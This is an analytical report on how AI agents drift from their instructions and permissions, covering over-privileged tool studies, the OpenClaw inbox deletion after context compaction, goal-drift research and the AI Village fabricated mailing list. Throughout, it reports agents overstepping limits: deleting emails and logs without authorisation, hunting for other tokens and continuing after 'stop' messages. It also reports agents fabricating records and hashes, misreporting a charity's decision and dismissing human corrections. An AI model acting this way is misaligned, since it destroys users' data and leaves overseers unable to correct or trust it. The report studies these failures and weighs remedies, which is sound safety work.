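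Language models are prone to becoming confused deputies, programs that misuse their permissions on behalf of a requester who lacks them. Suppose a reporting agent can read a sales database but not change it. It notices what look like duplicate orders, which inflate its totals, and asks a maintenance agent to remove them. The maintenance agent has permission to delete records, so it assumes the request is legitimate and deletes the orders, including genuine ones from customers who had bought the same thing twice.

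Nobody changed the reporting agent's permissions, and an audit would still list it as read-only, but it could delete anything that the maintenance agent would delete at its request. The agencies' patching agent, which can write anywhere in the file system, fails in the same way when an insider asks it to delete firewall logs.

### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it started. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running unseen, and keep their permissions, after someone shuts down their supervisor.

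OpenClaw, the agent in the gym case, shows how this can arise from an ordinary design choice. According to its documentation, sub-agents are not cancelled when their supervisor finishes, pauses to hand back control or runs out of time. A user can cancel the supervisor and its active sub-agents by typing "/stop". The design is useful because it allows a long job to continue after the agent that ordered it has finished. But if a supervisor times out while its sub-agent is moving files into an archive, a user who assumes that everything has stopped may start the task again, and two agents will then be moving the same files.

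Many frameworks put delegated work in a queue, and *DelegateGuard* (2026) warns that a worker may start running after somebody has cancelled the task it belongs to. Unless the cancellation also revoked the worker's permissions, the worker can still do the work.

There is little evidence of how often this happens. In one forum thread, *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal*, a user reported that each sub-agent started a new process. When the sub-agent finished, the process closed in the Mac's own terminal but not in Cursor's. This is at most a sign that software can lose track of sub-agents. It isn't evidence that any of them kept acting, since a leftover process may only be taking up memory.

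### Choosing the more powerful tool

The damage from excess permissions depends partly on whether agents use them. Access controls determine which tools an agent may use, but the agent chooses among the permitted tools when several would do the job.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this choice in 544 simulated scenarios with eleven models. Each scenario has six tools that can complete the task, three ordinary and three with more power than necessary. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications. One of the powerful tools skips these by writing directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools at first return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a service being down for maintenance. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged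 if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried every ordinary one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The behaviour was much more common after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

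The agent at PocketOS also went looking for more access after something failed. In a similar case, which Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking. Anthropic also describes a case with no error, in which Claude needed to set up read-only billing access but tried to assign a role with full control over the cloud account. Anthropic's automated check blocked the attempt.

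Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to prevent over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful tasks. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, one model's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the other's from 41.9% to 6.7%. Over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first model, and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second. This makes sense, because changing an employee's manager isn't harmful, so training a model to refuse harmful tasks wouldn't discourage it.

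Agents choose over-privileged tools partly because they don't know which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios in October on eight models, labelling each tool with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels in the same format about response times had no such effect. On most models, however, the privilege labels alone mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. Combining them with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks that an agent completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

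These percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents overreach, because every scenario puts three excessive tools within reach and makes the sensible ones fail, which a well-run company would try to avoid. Neither study includes newer models such as Claude Opus 5, and the stronger models tested were generally more restrained. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the main measure is too lenient in one respect: it doesn't count cases where an agent turns to a powerful tool after each ordinary one has failed once, even though a second attempt would have succeeded.

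### Permissions granted and permissions used

The usual way to look for excess access is to compare the permissions an identity (an account for a person or a program) has with the ones it has used. The gap tends to be very large. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis, which found that identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and a separate analysis, which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code platform GitHub had more privileges than they needed.

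Neither figure is specific to AI agents, and both are easy to misread. Cloud platforms divide access into many small permissions, so an identity can leave 99% of its permissions unused without most of them being dangerous. Some are still needed for emergencies, such as permission to restore a database. The GitHub figure counts every workflow with excess permissions, whether it has one spare permission or could delete everything.

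Vendor surveys of over-privileged agents are even weaker evidence. The companies that publish them usually sell tools for finding or removing excess access, and they choose the sample and the definition of "over-privileged". Respondents may be customers, or people who were already worried enough to answer. If a survey asks managers how many of their agents have too much access, they often have no inventory to check and can only give their impressions. Such surveys can show that managers are concerned, but not how large the excess is or how often it leads to harm.

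Even accurate logs aren't enough to determine which permissions an agent needs, because agents don't always use the least powerful tool available. Suppose a company reviews three months of activity and removes every permission its personnel agent hasn't used. If the agent once wrote directly to the employee database because the personnel system was down for maintenance, it will keep its permission to do so.

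## Drift in a single agent: the inbox deletion of February 2026

An agent can also do harm with permissions it needs for its job. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an OpenClaw agent to tidy her email and told it to wait for her approval before archiving or deleting anything. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On 23 February 2026 she reported that the agent had begun deleting her real inbox without asking. The most likely reason is that her instruction was no longer in the text given to the model.

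### Yue's account

Yue described the incident in posts on X, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. She had asked the agent to check this inbox "too" and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshot shows the agent running commands that searched the mailbox and moved messages to the trash. A comment in one command begins "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15".

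At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

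OpenClaw had a stop command. According to a reply on X reproduced by PC Gamer, the word "stop" would have aborted the run, but Yue never sent that word by itself. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) show that the developers promptly added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt an agent. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" would probably still fail.

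The evidence is Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. But she had little reason to invent an unflattering story that made her "the most talked about person at Meta" for a day (Fortune, 2026). Her explanation is less certain than the event. She wrote that her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, the replacement of earlier text by a shorter summary, and that her instruction got lost in the process. She also wrote that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one, and that she hadn't figured this part out. Both could be true, since compaction may have removed the instruction to wait and the agent may then have acted on a leftover "be proactive" instruction.

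### How compaction can drop an instruction

Models measure text in tokens, which in this sense are words or fragments of words, not credentials. OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a page of its documentation, explains what happens when a conversation has too many of them. Applied to Yue's inbox, the steps would be these:

1. Yue's instruction enters the context window as an ordinary message near the start of the job.
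2. The agent lists and reads emails, and every result adds text. With a test inbox, the job ends before the window fills up.
3. With a real inbox, the window nears its limit. The harness has a model summarise the older messages and puts the summary in their place. It keeps the most recent messages word for word, but by now these are mostly lists of emails.
4. The agent continues from the summary and the recent messages. If the summary records that it is clearing out old mail but omits the condition, the model has nothing in front of it that tells it to wait.

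The instruction still exists, because OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk, but the model no longer receives it.

The documentation describes a later version than Yue's, with safeguards that hers may have lacked. That version reserves a quarter of the summariser's input for the user's older messages and, by default, checks the finished summary for pending requests. It can still lose information. With a window of a million tokens, compaction starts at 750,000, but the summarising model receives only about 40,000 tokens of conversation, roughly a twentieth.

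Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the case in *Lost in Context Compaction* with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Their agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete any emails until told. The harness compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards.

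The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted data in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction, compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it. Losing the instruction made deletions much more likely, but most agents that lost it still deleted nothing.

The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, which suggests that the missing instruction was not the whole problem. Wang and colleagues describe a session that may explain why. Its summary replaced the request for suggestions with a task of deleting promotional and spam emails. Compaction can therefore change the task as well as drop its condition, and repeating only the condition does not restore the original task.

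Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, isolated the cause more directly. In each test session, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and did ordinary work until the harness compacted the conversation. The user then asked for something the rule forbade. None of the seven models broke a rule that was still in their context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions overall, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

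GLM-5.1 appeared immune only because it wrote good summaries. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when he restored the rule to the same summary. It also broke rules in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Whether an agent follows its rules thus seems to depend more on which model writes the summary than on which model acts on it.

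Chen's 30% comes from harsh conditions, since every session ended in a forbidden request and the summaries had a tight word limit. In a separate test of summary length, violations fell to 7% when the summary could run to 300 words. Two other results apply more directly to Yue's case. Rules in the system message, the standing instructions that a harness sends with every request, didn't decay at all, while rules a user typed into the conversation decayed by 50 percentage points. Models were also much more likely to break arbitrary rules specific to one organisation than rules against things they tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Deleting old email is normally helpful, so only Yue's message made it wrong.

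### Which instructions go missing

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on jobs that last for hours. In one test, the agent must rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, deriving its version from it, or going online. These three rules appear only once, in the first message. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Across the models, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, because each summary is based on the previous one and nothing restores a lost rule.

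The agents' work hardly suffered. For the two models with context windows of about a million tokens, compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference to their scores. An agent can reread its files to find out what it is building, but the ban on going online existed only in the conversation. A user who judges the agent by its progress therefore has no reason to suspect that it has lost a rule.

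Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of these constraints overall. It omitted only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

Wang and colleagues report that, across their main tests, summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Differences in set-up probably explain most of the gap. Wang and colleagues used mostly small models to write the summaries, and often inserted a constraint into unrelated conversations that they had joined together to reach 100,000 tokens. A summary is likely to omit a constraint that has little to do with the surrounding text. For current coding agents, 81% seems the better guide, although 44 sessions is a small sample. Neither figure measures how often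 accidents happen. In the program-building test, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain why they began.

### Rules that fade while still in view

An instruction can also lose influence while it is still in the context window. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested twelve models on a scripted debugging job of up to 25 turns under eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points.

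Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, yet it included the required incident number every time. Three of the four models with data for each rule showed this difference between prohibitions and requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules. The difference can mislead anyone checking on an agent, because required text is easy to look for and its presence suggests that the agent is still following its instructions.

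However, a ban on bullet points is very different from a ban on deleting databases. Gamage argues that a ban on disclosing server names has the same structure as a ban on bullet points, but didn't test one. The models got the rules from a file they read at turn 2, not from a system message, and the final request was for a detailed report, which makes bullet points more likely. Some of the models were also old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o. Fading seems real for some models, but this is weak evidence that a current agent would forget a serious prohibition after 16 turns.

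### Goal drift over long tasks

Other experiments test whether an agent keeps its overall goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system message set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while news articles and emails from stakeholders favoured the opposite goal of maximising profit. The messages contained no order to change the goal, so they resemble workplace pressure more than an attack, though real pressure is seldom so persistent.

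The main drift score is the share of the available budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. An agent that puts 80% into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. When the system message simply told the agents to maximise profit, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic message removed most of the drift.

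In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched back almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

Text length doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

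In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test over 30 steps with newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) and found essentially no drift. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted. The 2025 scores therefore shouldn't serve as estimates for current agents.

The explanation from 2025 has held up better than the scores. Menon and colleagues also had the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Several of them continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. An agent that keeps to its goal when it works alone may therefore still drift when it takes over from an agent that has already drifted.

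Resistance to drift also depends on which values are in conflict. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents whose system message included a constraint that clashed with a value such as privacy or security. The agents increasingly violated the constraint under pressure that appealed to such a value. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect than the pressure did. GPT-5 mini, one of the two steadiest models in the investment fund, drifted most towards the safety-related values. An agent that disregards its instructions for the sake of security is still doing something its principal didn't ask for.

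### Notes that turn into rules

Many agents keep notes in files that later sessions read. After Yue stopped her agent, it apologised and reported that it had saved a hard rule to memory: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. Tom's Hardware notes that text in this memory file effectively survives compaction. The file does survive, but the model follows a note in it only if the harness loads that note into the context again. In Chen's experiment, rules loaded into the conversation from memory decayed by 45 points after compaction, almost as much as rules typed by a user.

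Agents can also learn bad lessons from memory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store runs with good feedback and retrieve similar ones to guide later decisions. They can then turn something that worked under particular conditions into a general strategy. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that offers refunds to people who haven't asked for them. Each refund may well have pleased a customer, so no single step need look wrong.

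That work also found that agents can become less safe merely by accumulating memories, and that particular incidents can trigger this without a slow build-up. According to *SEABench* (2026), earlier research of this kind doesn't show whether a given failure came from a stored note or from chance, because it compares agents before and after they change. Yue similarly knew that old notes could affect her agent, but couldn't tell whether she had removed them all or whether one had contributed to the deletions. When several agents share files of such notes, one agent's note can influence the others as well.

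### Changes beneath an unchanged deployment

An agent's behaviour can also change because somebody changed its components. The provider may update the model, the operator may edit the system message, or a colleague may connect a new tool, while the user still sees it as the same agent.

A model may change while its name stays the same. Gamage accessed GPT-4o through a name that refers to whatever version the provider is running at the time. The takeover experiment by Menon and colleagues resembles an ordinary upgrade during a long job, in which the new model inherits the old one's history.

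Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system message after 15 steps, without mentioning this in the conversation. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, although Claude did much better when it could reason at length before acting. An operator who corrects an agent's instructions mid-task therefore can't assume that the correction has taken effect.

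New tools can affect compliance because the model has to read their descriptions. When Gamage added 20 tool descriptions, totalling about 10,000 tokens, some models complied less. In the two models where he tested why, the content of the descriptions accounted for at least 62% of the effect and their length for the rest. A team could therefore weaken an old prohibition by connecting an unrelated tool.

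Logs capture some of these causes much better than others:

| Source of drift | What the logs can show | What they usually leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | When it happened, the summary, and the full conversation before it | That the summary omits an instruction |
| Fading in a long context | The rule and the later violation | When or why the rule stopped working, since no event marks the change |
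| Notes in memory | The note and its author, if the harness keeps old versions of the file | Which note influenced which action |
| A new model | The model's name | Which version was behind the name |
| A new system message | Both versions, if the operator keeps them | Whether the agent adopted the new instructions |
| New tools | The list of tools, if the harness saves complete requests | Any effect on older rules |

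Compaction leaves the best trace, at least in OpenClaw. An investigator with access to Yue's machine could have checked whether the summary included her instruction. But the log records only that compaction started and finished, so somebody has to think to check the summary.

If the usual model fails to produce a summary because of certain provider errors, OpenClaw can try another model for that one compaction, but the session's settings still list the usual one. Chen's results suggest that this substitution could determine whether a rule survives.

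### The "Agent Drift" index

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, a single number for how far a system has moved from its early behaviour. The index combines twelve components in four groups. Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency (C) | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of the reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
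| Tool use (T) | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of use; values passed to them |
| Coordination between agents (I) | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed per handoff; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries (B) | 0.20 | Length of output; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

If each letter stands for the average of the three components in its group, the index is

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B.

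The first 20 interactions are the baseline. Rath calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and counts a system as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

In the paper's best-known result, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. "Detectable" here means an index below 0.85, a more sensitive threshold than the 0.75 in the definition. The lower end of the range is puzzling because, if the windows start after the baseline, the first complete one ends at interaction 70, too late for a quarter of the cases to have shown drift by interaction 52. The windows may overlap with the baseline, but Rath doesn't explain this.

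The more serious problem is that these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from deployed agents. Rath modelled the workflows on the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper states this in its abstract and methods, but its limitations section reads as though the data were real, so a reader who skips to it could easily take 73 for a measurement. That section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation windows of up to 18 months, which were also simulated.

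In a simulation, the time until drift depends on how fast the author makes the simulated agents drift. Operators therefore can't use the median to predict when trouble will start or to decide how often to restart an agent. The reported fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% has the same limitation, and its tiny p-value doesn't remove it, because a simulation can produce as many cases as its author likes. Rath also reports that drifting systems needed about three times as many human interventions, but this result is partly circular because the rate of intervention is one of the components that define drift.

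The index could still be useful for monitoring, since an operator can log most of its components. But it measures change rather than error, so an agent that misreads its instructions from the first day will look stable, while one that gets a new kind of work will look as though it is drifting. Yue's agent would have been hard to catch because it went from suggesting deletions to carrying them out within one job, and an average over 50 interactions might have registered the change only after much of the mail was gone.

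## Drift in a group of agents: the AI Village mailing list

Yue's agent worked alone, so a faulty summary could mislead only that agent, but agents that share files and messages can also mislead one another. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village spent days looking for a mailing list that had never existed.

The four agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. They belonged to the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, which is a project of the non-profit Sage. Each agent in the Village has its own computer, internet access and a memory that lasts between sessions, and they all share a group chat. At the time, the agents ran for two hours a day and visitors could write to them in the chat. The agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

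### Four days of searching

According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet treated this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same but also included three venue contacts, and o3 eventually added some media outlets.

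Accounts differ on how the search ended. AI Digest writes that the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed, while Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in. The search may also have lasted longer than four days. According to AI Digest's day-by-day timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, people corrected the agents on day 63 of the Village, and on day 73 an organiser was still telling them that some sign-up responses they thought they had lost had never existed. The second false belief may have grown out of the first, but the timeline is a summary written by a model and comes with a warning about inaccuracies.

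Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the list wasted more than eight hours of every agent's time. The agents worked two hours a day, so eight hours is four full days of work, and the figure may include some other tasks. Meanwhile, real guests were signing up unnoticed. According to the timeline, the agents knew of no confirmed guests two days before the event. Opus then checked the actual form and found eight. In the end, 23 people came.

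### How the list became a fact

Nobody has established why o3 invented the list. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* suggests that o3 tends to fill gaps with plausible placeholders and then forget that they are fake. For example, when it got stuck setting up a Twitter account, it made up a name and password. AI Digest found that o3 did this far more than the other agents, but hasn't traced the mailing list to a placeholder.

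Sonnet's file then served as evidence for the invention. It was weak evidence because the file was empty, but its name contained the right number and the word "Export", which implied that the data had come from somewhere. An agent that opened it could easily infer that the contents had gone missing, and so have a reason to keep searching. o3 also reported hashes for files that weren't there. A hash is a fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, so reporting one implies that the file exists.

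The agents' memories preserved the error. According to the AI Village blog, an agent is encouraged every 40 actions to write down what it wants to remember, and it starts its next session with those notes. When the notes get too long, the agent rewrites them. Based on outside observation of the Village, Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after enough summaries, only the conclusion remains and the doubts about it are lost. Each agent also had its own notes, so an agent that dropped the belief could pick it up again from the other three.

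That left the people in the chat arguing against what was written in four sets of notes and a file. Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement", meaning that the agents went along with one another too readily. *o3*, AI Digest's profile of the agent, gives some support for this. Over o3's whole time in the Village, other agents agreed to 96% of its requests and followed through on 71%. But o3 agreed to every request it received, so the others were probably not deferring to o3 in particular. Sycophancy also can't be the full explanation, because a sycophantic agent should have agreed with the people too.

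Kozobarich describes an incident, possibly the same one, that suggests other factors were involved. Agents spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated, and when people told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting. They relied on logs of their own search, which were evidence only that they had searched.

Not everything that agents share becomes part of the group's memory. Gemini emailed all the other agents a picture for the event, and they ignored it. AI Digest doesn't know what makes the difference, but one possibility is that the missing list gave the agents something to do and the picture didn't.

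### A wrong record instead of a wrong message

Reid and colleagues use the mailing list as their example of shared-understanding drift, in which agents adapt to one another until the facts, terms and files they rely on no longer match reality, even though each agent reasons validly from what it has. When an error passes down a chain of agents, an engineer can correct the first output and rerun the later steps. But in the Village, correcting o3 would have left the file and the other agents' notes in place, and any agent that read them later, including o3, could have restarted the search.

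By the paper's definition, shared-understanding drift has no seed error, but the mailing list clearly had one. The paper therefore calls the case a cascade that seeded a drift. That seems reasonable, since o3's invention explains how the search started but not why it continued after days of corrections.

Their retelling is less convincing where it says the shared file system carried the belief between agents "with no message ever being sent". In AI Digest's account, o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, so at least one message came before the file. A control that covered only files would have missed o3's original claim. Binksmith announces in *How the AI Village works* that researchers can now download more than a year of the agents' records, which may show how much of the belief's spread happened through the chat.

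### Memetic drift: agreement by chance

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studies how a group of agents can come to agree on something that none of them preferred at the start. In the experiments, agents repeatedly choose a name for the same object, and no name is correct. In each exchange, a randomly chosen speaker picks a name and a randomly chosen listener adjusts to it. The model of this process treats an agent's belief as a set of probabilities, one for each name, and the listener updates them as follows:

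new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × message

α is the adaptation rate, between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2 and a listener is evenly split between "Dog" and "Cat", hearing "Cat" raises its probability of saying "Cat" from 50% to 60%. The next listener is then more likely to hear "Cat" too, so each agent treats the previous agent's arbitrary choice as evidence. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with the random drift of genes in a population.

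To measure agreement, Tanaka averages the agents' probabilities for each name, squares the averages and adds them up. With K names, the result, U, runs from 1/K when the group is evenly split to 1 when everyone agrees. If N agents start evenly split and each message contains m names, then after t exchanges U is approximately

U = 1 − (1 − 1/K) × exp(−α²t / (mN²)).

The number of exchanges needed to reach agreement therefore grows with the square of the group's size, so 24 agents need about 36 times as many as four. Groups of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents roughly followed this pattern.

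A slight bias changes the outcome. If h is the strength of a bias towards one of two names, the probability that this name wins is roughly

1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α)).

A bias of 0.01 raises an evenly split speaker's chance of saying "Cat" from 50% to 50.25%. With this bias, α at 0.2 and one name per message, "Cat" wins about 60% of the time among eight agents and almost always among 800. GPT-4o behaved much like this. Its results varied between runs in groups of eight, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

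Reid and colleagues cite this paper on how a fabrication can become an apparent fact, but it fits the mailing list only partly. In both cases, one agent's output becomes another's evidence, so agreement alone doesn't show that anyone has checked. But the naming game has no false answers, its agents start out neutral, and nobody outside the group can correct them. In the Village, o3 made a definite claim that the other agents could have checked. Their readiness to go along with requests looks more like a bias towards confident claims than like chance. If so, the formula suggests that adding more agents of the same kind would make the group more likely to settle on the false claim.

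### Constraint drift: rules that stop working

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, are concerned with rules instead of facts. They define constraint drift as the "loss of operational force" of a safety rule while agents work. A rule has operational force if it is available when an agent acts, is tied to the permission the agent is using, can be checked against what the action would do, and leaves enough evidence to reconstruct the decision later. They describe five ways to lose it, which match the Village unevenly:

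| Type of drift | What goes wrong | Closest match in the Village |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary omits or blurs a rule | People's corrections didn't last |
| Authority | A delegated permission widens, for example from reading to editing | None reported |
| Information flow | Sensitive data enters messages, memory or tool calls | None reported |
| Accountability | The log doesn't show why an action was allowed | Nothing on the file showed what it was based on |
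| Utility-induced | An agent gets better results by weakening a rule | Agents filled the list with unrelated addresses, though no known rule forbade it |

Their remedy is to keep important rules outside the conversation. The system turns each rule into a signed token:

token = Sign(identifier, hash of the rule's text, test, scope, priority, expiry, version)

A program can run the test. Before a critical action, the system confirms that the agent is working from the current rules, that its delegated permission covers the action, that the action would send data only where it is allowed to go, and that every test passes. It then logs the decision. Each log entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry leaves a trace.

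Li and colleagues tried a reduced version on 4,979 recorded runs in which groups of agents handled private information. Without protection, private data leaked into 27.2% of final answers and 68.8% of internal messages. Filtering only the final answers cut their leak rate to 2.9% but left the rate for internal messages unchanged. Checking every channel cut the rate for internal messages to 3.3%. This improvement isn't surprising, since the system removed the same data it was checking for, and the agents couldn't react because the runs had already happened. The more useful finding is that clean final answers were almost no guide to what agents had passed to one another.

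The test didn't cover delegated permissions, and signed rules wouldn't have stopped the agents from searching for the mailing list. A signature proves who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. The approach could still have protected a correction if an organiser had issued a signed notice that no such list existed and the harness had shown it to every agent in each session. The correction then wouldn't have depended on the agents' own notes.

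### When a false record becomes a security failure

The mailing list gave nobody access to anything, so any link to a security failure is an inference. Suppose several agents manage a company's cloud accounts, and one of them invents an approval for a migration agent to change production data. A second agent, asked to look up the approval, creates a file called "Approved-production-writers" and adds the migration agent to it. A third, which has permission to grant access, finds the file and issues the migration agent a credential. The migration agent can now change production data, although nobody authorised it and no attacker was involved.

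The outcome depends on what the company treats as proof of authorisation. If approvals are in a system that agents can read but not change, and the credential service checks that system itself, the service will refuse a request based on the invented approval. If an agent with administrative permissions can act on a shared note, the note in effect grants access. It would be just as dangerous for agents to reject a correction. If they trust their own notes over people, they could keep allowing someone access after an administrator announces that it has ended.

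The closest documented case comes from a game, described by Kozobarich, in which Village agents built software together while some secretly acted as saboteurs. The group voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let their vote stand, and one recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". A false record of which agent deserved trust therefore remained after the administrator's correction, though it affected only a place in the game.

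*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports a related security failure in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. But this happened during a two-week exercise in which researchers tried to make agents fail, and the summary of the findings doesn't attribute the obedience to a false shared record.

### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring changes to the shared chat and files. This would have flagged a file with no source, and someone might have deleted it on the first day. But people did notice the error and said so repeatedly. They mainly needed a way to make the correction last, such as removing the claim from every agent's notes as well as deleting the file.

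A provenance label records who created a file and on what evidence. Sonnet's file could have been labelled "created by Claude Sonnet 3.7 at o3's request; no source data", which would have distinguished it from a real export. The harness would have to fill in the creator and time, since an agent that invents a list can also invent its source. The label would also have to be copied into the agents' notes along with the claim, because once the claim was there, the agents no longer needed Sonnet's file to keep believing it.

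Even then, agents may not give the label enough weight. In autumn 2025, Village agents promoted a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned it down. Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the charity had "validated" the tool. According to AI Village, Opus 4.1 had both that claim and its own record of the rejection in memory, yet it told outsiders that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. In the sabotage game, Kozobarich writes, one agent denied a confession it had posted in the chat, and the others came to doubt the evidence even after another agent produced the timestamped log.

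Using models from three companies didn't prevent the spread among the four agents, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. Using different models helps when several agents might otherwise make the same mistake independently. Here only o3 invented the list, and the error spread because the others accepted it. Diversity might still slow such a spread, but we can't tell from a single case without a comparison group.

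Checking claims against an outside source looks more promising. Opus found the eight real guests as soon as it opened the sign-up form. Checking that a list never existed is harder, because a search would also fail if the list had been lost. A better check would have been to ask where the 93 names came from, and to drop the list if no agent could point to a form or message that had collected them.

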